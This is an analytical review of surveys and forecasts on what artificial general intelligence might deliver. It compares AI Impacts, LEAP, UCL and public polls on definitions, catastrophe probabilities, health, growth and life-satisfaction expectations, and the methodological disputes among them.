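# What experts and the public expect artificial general intelligence to deliver

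## What does it mean to ask what general AI would deliver?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) traces the ambition to build it from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where modern AI research began, to the mission statements of today's companies, such as OpenAI's promise to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Researchers have surveyed AI experts about such machines since at least 2009, mostly to learn when they might arrive. More recently, forecasting panels, pollsters and AI companies have also asked both specialists and the public what advanced AI will be good for. Their results differ, partly because people disagree and partly because the studies asked about different things.

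### Where the threshold sits

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) defines AGI as AI systems that achieve or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. This definition doesn't specify how wide the range is, which humans set the standard or how much the system may cost to run. Researchers who ask respondents for a date or a probability have to settle these details, and two of the largest survey projects did so differently.

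*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on surveys run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The surveys use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

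The other definition belongs to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, the US public and superforecasters, people with proven records in past forecasting tournaments. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets it out, AGI is a commercially available system that passes two tests:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
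- Running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

A system that did every kind of office work superbly, but cost three times as much as the staff it could replace and could not rewire a house, would be AGI under LEAP's definition. It would not be HLMI, because it could not do the wiring and would cost more than human workers. LEAP's definition is stricter in one respect, since it requires a product on the market, while HLMI only has to be feasible. These differences also affect the benefits, because cheap labour of every kind, including physical work, would make for a very different economy from expert office work at up to five times the human wage.

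Definitions vary even within a single publication. A footnote to the same LEAP results describes AGI as a system that outperforms the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a much higher bar than the 90th percentile. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reserves the term for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as experts would, even when a complicated project takes months. Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, gave a looser definition to the experts it canvassed in 2023, telling them that AGI can apply knowledge across a wide range of tasks and domains. If the threshold is loose enough, AGI is already here. *Levels of AGI* cites researchers who in 2023 called the language models of the time AGIs.

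### Machines, people and society

"Deliver" is nearly as ambiguous. Some survey questions concern properties of the machine, such as whether it is reliable, meaning that it consistently does what it should without errors its user must catch, or whether it can reason its way to a justified answer. Grace and colleagues asked whether users in 2028 would be able to know an AI system's true reasons for a choice. Other questions concern changes in people. LEAP's panellists judged whether AI would make people better or worse at solving problems, making difficult decisions, thinking creatively and forming relationships. Still others concern changes in society. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers disease deaths, life expectancy, economic growth and life satisfaction.

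AI can become more capable without making its users more capable. An Israeli lawyer in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* saves time by having AI review contracts, but fears losing the ability to read them unaided. Progress in AI also doesn't automatically benefit society. Many LEAP forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would soon do much to cut deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, because poverty and weak health systems keep those deaths high. A finding about "reasoning" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to the machine's reasoning or the user's.

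"Stability" has three senses. People sometimes call a machine stable when it works dependably, though "reliable" is clearer. In politics, stability is social order that withstands shocks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* comes close to this sense with LEAP forecasts of the chance that top-ten economies slide into authoritarianism. Writers on the long-term future also use the word for institutions that last a very long time, perhaps because AI helps whoever is in charge to stay there. A dictatorship that nobody can remove is extremely stable in this last sense, but LEAP counts it as a risk. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore both answer yes to "Will AI make the world more stable?" and mean opposite things.

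### Forecasts, hopes and judgements of value

Grace and colleagues asked researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from extremely good (such as rapid growth in human flourishing) to extremely bad (such as human extinction).

People can hope for things that are unlikely to happen. For example, Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, asked its users, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?"

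A value judgement is about what ought to happen. Grace and colleagues also included a question of this kind, on how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now.

We can't infer what people value from what they forecast. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, which is a forecast. 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, which is a value judgement. A researcher who expected scaling to work could also have chosen the cautious option.

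Many survey questions don't separate how likely an outcome is from how bad it would be. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, and they acknowledge that the answers cannot show whether people found a scenario especially likely, especially disastrous or both. The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll covered in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* has the same ambiguity. In that poll, 33% of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, but some of them may have meant a high probability and others that any chance of extinction is a serious risk.

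### Four ways of asking

In a representative poll, the sample resembles a whole population, or the pollster weights it until it does. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) is based on interviews with 2,051 US adults over three days in September 2026, weighted by gender, age, race, education and past vote, and has a margin of error of plus or minus 2.5 points. Of the four instruments, only a representative poll can estimate what share of a country holds a view, though it cannot show whether the view is right. The margin of error also does not cover every source of error. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, based on 1,004 registered voters, includes a warning that the wording and order of questions can also influence results.

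Without that kind of sampling, percentages are hard to interpret. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) compared AI practitioners with members of the public recruited through university mailing lists, social media and SurveySwap, a site for exchanging survey responses. They kept 212 public respondents. Most of the sample was European, over half were millennials, and technology was the largest field of work among the public group, at 30%. Of the public respondents, 83% viewed AI's present effect on society negatively, while 57% of Americans in the ABC poll called AI bad for society. The gap might come from geography, the wording of the questions, or the sort of person who volunteers for a survey on Reddit, and the data cannot separate these explanations. Loakman and Lin acknowledge that their sample is not representative.

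Surveys of AI researchers cover a narrower group of people, but one that knows the technology well. The 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey drew 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Grace and colleagues caution that these respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and their answers depended heavily on the form of the question. Some respondents named the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a given chance of being feasible, while others gave the chance for a given year. The 50% mark was 17 years away with the first format and 34 years away with the second. The difference was larger when the survey asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks: the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2116, though the two events seem almost identical. That looks like a framing effect, in which answers change because of wording or format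 and not because of belief. Grace and colleagues are not certain of this, since the questions leading up to the two items also differed.

Critics also object to the choice of questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of the questions are asked from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Grace and colleagues checked for participation bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but such a check can easily miss people who stay away because they dislike the questions.

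O'Donovan and colleagues share the objection, and built their own survey of AI researchers around lists of possible benefits and harms plus an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. These results are compatible, because someone can think extinction has a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about misinformation that is already spreading. The open question has the advantage of not suggesting an answer, but the survey's low participation is a weakness, since only 4,260 of the 99,516 researchers invited (about 4%) ended up in the final data.

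LEAP specialises in conditional forecasts. Its panellists read descriptions of slow and rapid AI progress by 2030 and forecast the same quantity under each. The median expert, for example, expects US life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. A single forecast would mix opinions about how fast AI will advance with opinions about what effects it will have. Separating them is an improvement, but the ten-year gap still doesn't isolate AI's effect, because a world with rapid AI progress might differ in other ways as well. The Forecasting Research Institute says only that its scenarios let it "partially identify" the extra risk. Nobody can score the forecasts for 2100 until then, either.

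In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal pointed out that one question about the scenarios asked panellists to predict how the panel itself would later classify AI progress, rather than give their own probability that each scenario would come true. The institute revised its report. A commenter on the post also objected that the "slow" scenario already assumes extremely aggressive progress. If so, the difference between the slow and rapid scenarios understates what forecasters would expect from AI compared with a world where it barely improves.

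Open interviews instead let people name the benefits themselves. In December 2025 an AI interviewer built on Claude talked with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries, and other Claude-based tools then sorted each person's main wish into a category. Interviews can uncover reasons that tick-box questions would miss. Many people began with productivity but, when asked why they wanted it, ended up talking about time with their families. The recorded answer therefore depends on how much the interviewer follows up. The percentages also describe active users of one company's product, not the world's population, and those users were asked about their hopes before their fears.

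### Most polls ask about "AI"

The ABC, CBS and Fox polls ask about "AI", not AGI, as does the poll in AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, where about 8 in 10 US adults call it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Respondents may be picturing a chatbot, a self-driving truck or a superintelligence. The benefits people name are often those of a good tool. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public-attitude studies, finds that the leading ones are health care, efficiency and convenience; in one British survey, 44.6% said they would use AI to save time. Such answers are only indirect evidence of what people expect from AGI, especially when a question gives no date or level of capability.

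A few studies do use the term. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) covers Swedish expectations of AGI, but as one development alongside better living standards and the deterioration of democracy, so it does not show whether people think AGI would cause either. In its 2023 canvassing, Imagining the Digital Future asked 231 experts three tick-box questions about AGI, none of which concerned what it would deliver. The questions were whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved, how its advance made them feel, and whether it could pose an existential risk.

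No known survey has asked people to rank reliability, reasoning and stability against one another. The nine categories of wishes in Anthropic's interviews include none of the three. LEAP asked about human decision-making in one wave and authoritarianism in another, on different scales. Loakman and Lin's list of areas that AI might help or harm includes the trustworthiness of information, which is close to reliability, but the list covers domains such as health care and research and was not designed for this comparison. The ranking therefore has to be assembled from separate studies.

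Results from different surveys need to be compared with care. Unreliability came up as a worry for 27% of Anthropic's interviewees, while 4% of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues named AI's performance, meaning errors and limits in accuracy, as their main worry. The interviewees could raise as many worries as they liked, and averaged 2.3 each, but the researchers had to pick one, so the gap doesn't show that users care far more about reliability than researchers do. Differences in recruitment can also complicate comparisons between experts and the public. Imagining the Digital Future's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions* compares a nationally representative survey of US adults with a canvassing of experts that the centre calls non-scientific, and some of the difference between the two groups may come from how each was recruited.

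## How good or bad do researchers expect human-level AI to be?

Most AI researchers who have answered this question expect human-level AI to do more good than harm, and a majority also put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more. The most detailed evidence comes from the October 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, which Grace and colleagues published in a journal two years later.

### Five outcomes that add up to 100%

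In the survey's central question, respondents assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five possible long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), ranging from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The question did not specify when HLMI would arrive, so researchers who expected it by 2030 could give the same answer as those who thought it was a century away.

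In the results, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, while 58% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. Many people belong to both groups. Two invented respondents, Ana and Ben, show how that works:

| Outcome | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 25% | 5% |
| On balance good | 35% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 50% |
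| Extremely bad | 10% | 2% |

Ana is a net optimist because she gives good outcomes a 60% chance and bad ones 25%, but she gives something like extinction a 10% chance. Ben is a net pessimist, at 30% good and 52% bad, but he gives such a catastrophe only a 2% chance. Answers like Ana's are common. 48% of net optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of net pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

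A net optimist in this sense may still think HLMI isn't worth building. Suppose Ana scores an extremely good outcome at +10, a good one at +3, a neutral one at 0 and a bad one at −3. Leaving extinction aside, her expected score is 0.25 × 10 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.15 × 3 = 3.1. Her 10% chance of extinction cancels this if she scores extinction at −31, about three times as bad as an extremely good outcome is good. Plenty of people would score it much lower. Grace and colleagues collected probabilities but no such scores, so the 68% figure shows which outcomes researchers find likelier, but not whether they think HLMI is worth the risk.

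Researchers were more hopeful in 2016, when the median probability of an extremely good outcome was 20%, than in 2022 and 2023, when it was 10%. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in all three surveys. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and asked a similar question. Grace and colleagues report that the medians were 20% for extremely good, 27% for on balance good, 16% for neutral, 10% for on balance bad and 2% for extremely bad. (Medians for separate outcomes don't have to add up to 100%.) If the samples are comparable, the median for extremely good outcomes fell between 2019 and the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

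Although the median stayed at 5%, the share of respondents giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38% between 2022 and 2023, and the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can stay the same for years while opinion shifts on either side of it, and then jump.

### How solid is the 5%?

Almost every respondent also answered one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Of those asked how likely future AI advances were to cause this, 47% gave a probability of at least 10%. The share was 51% among those asked about human inability to control advanced AI causing it, and 41% among those asked about AI advances causing it within 100 years.

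The median answer was 10% for extinction through loss of control of AI, against 5% for extinction from AI advances in general. That is slightly odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Different random groups answered the two questions, so chance could account for some of the gap. Naming a specific mechanism may also make a disaster easier to picture.

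"Researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" is a misleading summary of the survey, because the answers don't separate literal extinction from severe disempowerment and other terrible outcomes. Katja Grace, who leads the project, acknowledges this in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction, and she thinks literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability.

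People who write 5% may not mean 5%. Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that college graduates gave estimates of existential risk nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million risk and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and that many respondents gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as rounding. This seems right, and makes it likely that the researchers meant what they wrote, but it doesn't show that they estimate such risks well. When Karger and colleagues asked about extinction from AI by 2100, the median superforecaster said 0.38% and the median AI expert 3%. That question was narrower, since it had a deadline and left out disempowerment, but the two groups still gave very different answers to identical wording.

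The respondents also may not be representative. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and at least one prominent invitee declined because he disliked the questions. The invitation, however, described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Grace's best evidence against a biased sample comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, so AI safety enthusiasts aren't producing the result.

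Sceptics who refuse to answer could still bias the result. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that opinions about the survey might explain about 10% of refusals. If that's correct, these people would make up 8.5% of everyone contacted. If all of them would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to about 53%, still a majority. This assumes that the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied. A wider review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), raises the opposite possibility, that expert surveys attract too many researchers who are optimistic about their field.

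### All tasks or all jobs

The survey's least stable answers are about timing. Respondents put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2047 and on the automation of all occupations by 2116. The gap between these two dates also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

The questions that came first probably explain part of the gap between the two dates. Before dating the automation of all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, which likely led them to choose a later date. The HLMI question had no such preliminary questions, and respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues also asked how far respondents' own research areas had come towards human level. Projecting that progress forward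 gave a median of 19 years, close to the HLMI date.

This matters because the good-or-bad question asked about HLMI. Some respondents may have imagined a world where machines are very capable but most people still have jobs for decades. Machines that fully met the definition could produce a much harsher labour market or a much richer society. Grace and colleagues tried several wordings of the question about catastrophe, but they don't report asking how good or bad the world would be once all occupations were automatable, so the optimistic results have been tested less than the fearful ones.

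The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than humans at every profession would exist within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

### The newer wave

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a fourth round of the survey. AI Impacts conducted it in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies (10%), and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2047 to 2042, and the equivalent date for automating all occupations moved from 2116 to 2098, leaving a gap of 56 years.

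The median answer to the general extinction-or-disempowerment question doubled from 5% to 10%, with a mean of 18.3%. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Researchers became more worried, but by less than the medians suggest. Pooling the 2023 answers in the same way puts about 47% at or above 10%, so a change of four or five percentage points was enough to move the median from one round number to the next.

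Portfolio adds that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it draws its sample. Its answers are also two years old. In a smaller poll, the technology publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in early October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be very or fairly good, 19.4% somewhat negative and 9.7% extremely negative. In the same poll, 22.3% said that AGI, defined as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, already exists. With 103 respondents, a few people can move any of these figures by several points.

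### Earlier surveys

The oldest results are more positive, at least among enthusiasts. After AGI-11, a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence, James Barrat and Ben Goertzel emailed participants asking them to mark as true or false the statement that AGI, "however I define it", would be a net positive event for humankind. Mills, in *AGI-11 survey*, reports that about 85% of the 60 people who replied chose true, and that many used the comment box to complain about the options. People who attend a conference on building AGI are unlikely to think it is a bad idea, and the format would have put Ana, who sees a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, in the same group as someone with no worries.

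Respondents who could spread their probability across outcomes gave a darker picture. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. The results of later surveys varied with the question. In 2022, 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In 2023, 72% of 216 computer science professors were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end". Grace and colleagues cite both results and consider their own broadly in line with this earlier work. That seems reasonable, because people can think a catastrophe is plausible and still expect things to go well.

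### Benefits against risks

The University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues asked about AI in general. The team collected responses in summer 2024, according to its first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two roughly equal, and 9% saw more risks.

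The benefits respondents picked were mostly practical. Access to education came first at 75%, followed by making jobs easier (72%), better access to health care (57%) and easier household tasks (55%). The risks they picked included misinformation (77%), use of personal data without consent (65%), cybercrime (59%) and less social interaction (47%). Both lists could describe AI as it was in 2024. On the one statement about AGI, that AI research will inevitably lead to it, 51% agreed and 24% disagreed. Tech Brew notes that those who agreed were more likely to see more benefits than risks.

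The London survey's 54% may not be a less optimistic result than the 68% in Grace's survey, because the London question had a middle option, which a third of respondents chose. Someone like Ana could easily have chosen it. She could also have chosen "more benefits than risks", and her answer would then not show the 10% chance she gives to catastrophe. Karanam, a member of the London team, says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that their survey suggests researchers aren't concerned. The data don't support that conclusion, because the 3% who named existential risk were asked for their single biggest worry.

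AI Impacts also criticizes the London survey's methods. It notes that the London survey had a 4% response rate, compared with 15% for its own. It also says the London team didn't fully describe how it chose whom to invite and appears to have excluded 20% of completed surveys. AI Impacts is defending a competing survey, but the response rates aren't in dispute.

### How big will the change be?

LEAP's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of a panel that started in June 2025 with over 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. LEAP surveys the same people each month, which is a big advantage over AI Impacts' approach of drawing a new sample each time. When the average moves, LEAP's researchers can check whether individuals changed their minds or different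 people replied.

LEAP measures AI's overall importance on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is a technology of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans. Panellists divide their probability among the levels that AI might reach by 2040.

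The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in April and May 2026 the experts gave, on average, a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity (35% for Level 8, 24% for Level 9 and 11% for Level 10). Superforecasters gave almost the same split (34%, 23% and 8.5%).

The institute had asked the same question nine months earlier. Among those who answered both times, the experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of all repeat respondents, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. The share of experts who considered Level 8 the most likely rose more clearly, from 38% to 53%. The mean is only a rough summary, because it treats every step on the scale as equal, while a technology of the millennium should by its name be ten times rarer than a technology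 of the century.

The scale also does not measure whether the change is good or bad. A technology that cured most diseases and one that ended democracy could both reach Level 9. A separate LEAP question covers AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years, which 57.5% of experts expected to be somewhat or very positive. LEAP's forecasts of particular benefits, such as longer lives, give more detail on what the gains would be.

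### A dispute over wording

For LEAP's first report, in 2025, panellists predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" the slow, moderate or rapid scenario when they judge AI progress at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario. The institute misreported this predicted share of panellists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. If a forecaster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning could be 70% or 90%, rather than 55%.

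titotal worked through the consequences, and a version of that example shows the size of the problem. Take a panellist who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, this person expects 90% of the panel to say so. If it isn't, 20% will say so anyway. LEAP scores answers by squared error, which rewards predicting the average share, and here that is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%. If the institute scored by absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%. A panellist who misread the question and gave a personal probability would write 23%. One belief can therefore produce three different answers, and nobody can tell from the published average how many panellists were answering which question. At least one superforecaster admitted to having misread it.

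The institute chose this design because forecasters may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. A direct question would then have no agreed answer to score, but the panel's votes can be counted. In a reply to Bouchard's post, Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, at first defended presenting the results as probabilities but agreed that the report should say "best matching". The institute later went further, changing the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, also of the institute, maintained that each of the report's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that one faulty question doesn't invalidate the rest.

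The correction makes the description accurate, but we still don't know what the experts believed about rapid progress. titotal proposes asking for that probability directly and adding separate questions that can be scored. In spring 2026 the institute took a middle course for AGI, asking for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that it exists. The median expert said 80%. This question does elicit a probability, but a panellist who distrusts the rest of the panel could still give a number that differs from their own probability that AGI will arrive.

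## What gains in health, wealth and happiness do experts forecast?

The median expert on LEAP's panel expects rapid AI progress to reduce deaths from infectious disease, lengthen lives and speed up economic growth in rich countries, but expects people to be about as satisfied with their lives as they are today. The Forecasting Research Institute collected these forecasts between 16 June and 7 July 2026, in a wave of the survey on benefits.

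### Health

About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. The median expert expects 1.65 million deaths from these diseases in 2050 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Those are falls of 34% and 80%, or about 1.5% and 5.8% a year. Superforecasters and the public also expect fewer deaths if progress is rapid, but with smaller gaps between the scenarios.

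The forecasters who doubted that new treatments could overcome poverty and weak health systems have a strong case. Doctors can already cure most cases of tuberculosis and malaria, and a better drug doesn't help much where the existing one doesn't reach patients. Several forecasters replied that AI might reduce poverty, which would save lives even without new medicines. But that depends on economic growth in poor countries, where the same panel expects AI to make less difference than in rich ones.

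The median expert forecasts that US life expectancy, which was 79 in 2023, will be 85 in 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. These figures are for period life expectancy, which is how long a newborn would live on average if that year's death rates at each age never changed. It rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023. The forecasts also span 77 years, so the slow forecast (a gain of 6 years) is less than half the past pace and the rapid forecast (16 years) is only slightly above it.

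Extra years of life are probably harder to gain now than in the past, which may be why this gain seems modest for a world of rapid AI progress. Many past gains came from preventing deaths in childhood and middle age, each of which adds decades to a life. Forecasters also expected the gains to go disproportionately to people with higher incomes, though optimists thought AI would tackle the main causes of death in ways that could benefit most Americans. Some pointed out that people in Monaco and San Marino already live much longer than Americans, so the US could improve a lot just by catching up.

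### Growth

Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year over the past two decades. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects them to be growing at 5% a year in 2050. An economy doubles in about 35 years at a steady 2% and in about 14 years at a steady 5%. The experts forecast only the rate in 2050, not how growth would reach it or whether it would last. If growth climbed steadily from 2% in 2026 to 5% in 2050, the economy in 2050 would be about 2.3 times its present size, compared with 1.6 times if growth stayed at 2% and 3.2 times if it jumped to 5% immediately.

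Emerging and developing economies grew by nearly 6% a year in the 2000s and by 4.4% in 2025. The median expert expects them to grow by around 6% in 2050 even if AI progress is rapid. This would be good for people in those countries, but it would slow their convergence with rich ones. If both populations stay constant, a country with a quarter of a rich country's income per person would catch up in about 60 years by growing at 4.4% a year while the rich country grows at 2%. If the rates were 6% and 5%, it would take about 146 years.

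Poor countries have usually become richer as workers moved from low-productivity jobs into high-productivity ones, and some respondents thought AI would prevent this shift. Robots could also make it cheaper to manufacture goods in rich countries again.

The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies will be growing by at least 10% a year in 2050, and the same chance that emerging and developing economies will be growing by at least 11%.

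### Why the gap between scenarios isn't AI's effect

Worlds with rapid AI progress may also differ from the others in other ways, so the ten-year gap in life expectancy doesn't show that AI would add ten years to American lives. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives this warning about similar scenarios in its own survey.

An invented example shows how large the problem could be. Suppose AI has no effect on growth. Growth is 3% in a peaceful world and 1% in a world with a major war, and the two worlds are equally likely. Rapid AI progress happens in 30% of peaceful worlds but only 10% of worlds with a major war, because war interrupts the supply of chips. Three-quarters of the worlds with rapid progress are then peaceful, and their average growth is 2.5%. Average growth in the remaining worlds is about 1.9%. A forecaster who understood all this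 would report a gap of 0.6 percentage points, even though AI caused none of it.

The scenarios also stop at 2030, which has the opposite effect. A world that fits the slow description in 2030 could have extraordinary AI by 2045, and its citizens would have more than fifty years to benefit before 2100. For life expectancy in particular, the gap may partly measure the benefit of getting powerful AI early rather than the benefit of getting it at all.

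### Why life satisfaction stays flat

The Gallup World Poll asks people to rate their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, where 10 is the best possible life for them. The world average was 5.44 in 2025 and has barely changed in over a decade. Most of LEAP's median forecasts rise only to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, and none exceeds 6.1 in any scenario.

Forecasters pointed out that even the 2008 financial crash, COVID-19 and recent inflation had hardly changed the global average score. Those who predicted flat or falling scores also argued that few people would share in the wealth from AI, and that AI might bring a "crisis in human purpose".

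People's lives could improve even if the score stays flat. The ladder averages the ratings of people who are alive in a given year, so someone who rates life at 6 every year has the same effect on each year's average whether they die at 79 or 95. Extra years therefore don't raise the score unless people also rate them more highly. Ratings could also stay the same while lives improve if AI raises people's idea of the best possible life.

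Growth figures can miss the value of chatbots, because people often pay little or nothing for them. LEAP panellists also predicted how much US chatbot users would need to be paid, on average, to give up AI for a month. The median expert and the median superforecaster both predicted about $450 for 2026, and $1,500 for 2030 if progress is rapid. In experiments from 2019, people wanted about $17,530 a year to give up search engines and $8,414 to give up email, though the Forecasting Research Institute warns that the methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

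Respondents noted that a minority of heavy users accounts for most of this average. For example, if nine people would give up AI for $50 a month and a tenth person would want $4,050, the average is $450, which is far from the amount any of them would want.

### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey. The expert sample is small. The team contacted 4,866 experts and kept 121, about 2.5%, only two of whom came from its list of well-known economists.

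In the study's slow scenario for 2030, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches them on cost and reliability. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, a moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows the median forecasts for 2050, with growth averaged over the preceding five years. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

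| Group | Growth, overall forecast | Growth, rapid AI | Participation, overall forecast | Participation, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The economists' overall forecast of 2.5% growth is close to the recent US rate but optimistic compared with other forecasts. Only one of nine government and private forecasts for the late 2020s was higher, and the two comparable forecasts for the late 2040s were 1.3% and 1.6%.

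Economists who expected capable AI but ordinary growth mostly cited slow adoption. Electrification, cars and personal computers all took decades to show up in productivity figures. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may also have relied too heavily on historical trends, because the survey displayed them prominently.

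Under rapid progress, the economists' forecasts are dramatic by recent standards but not unprecedented. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, notes that the richest 10% of US households last held 80% of the country's wealth in 1939. The median economist expects them to hold that much again in 2050, up from 71% in 2023. The economists' 80% interval for growth in 2050 is wide, from 1% to 7%.

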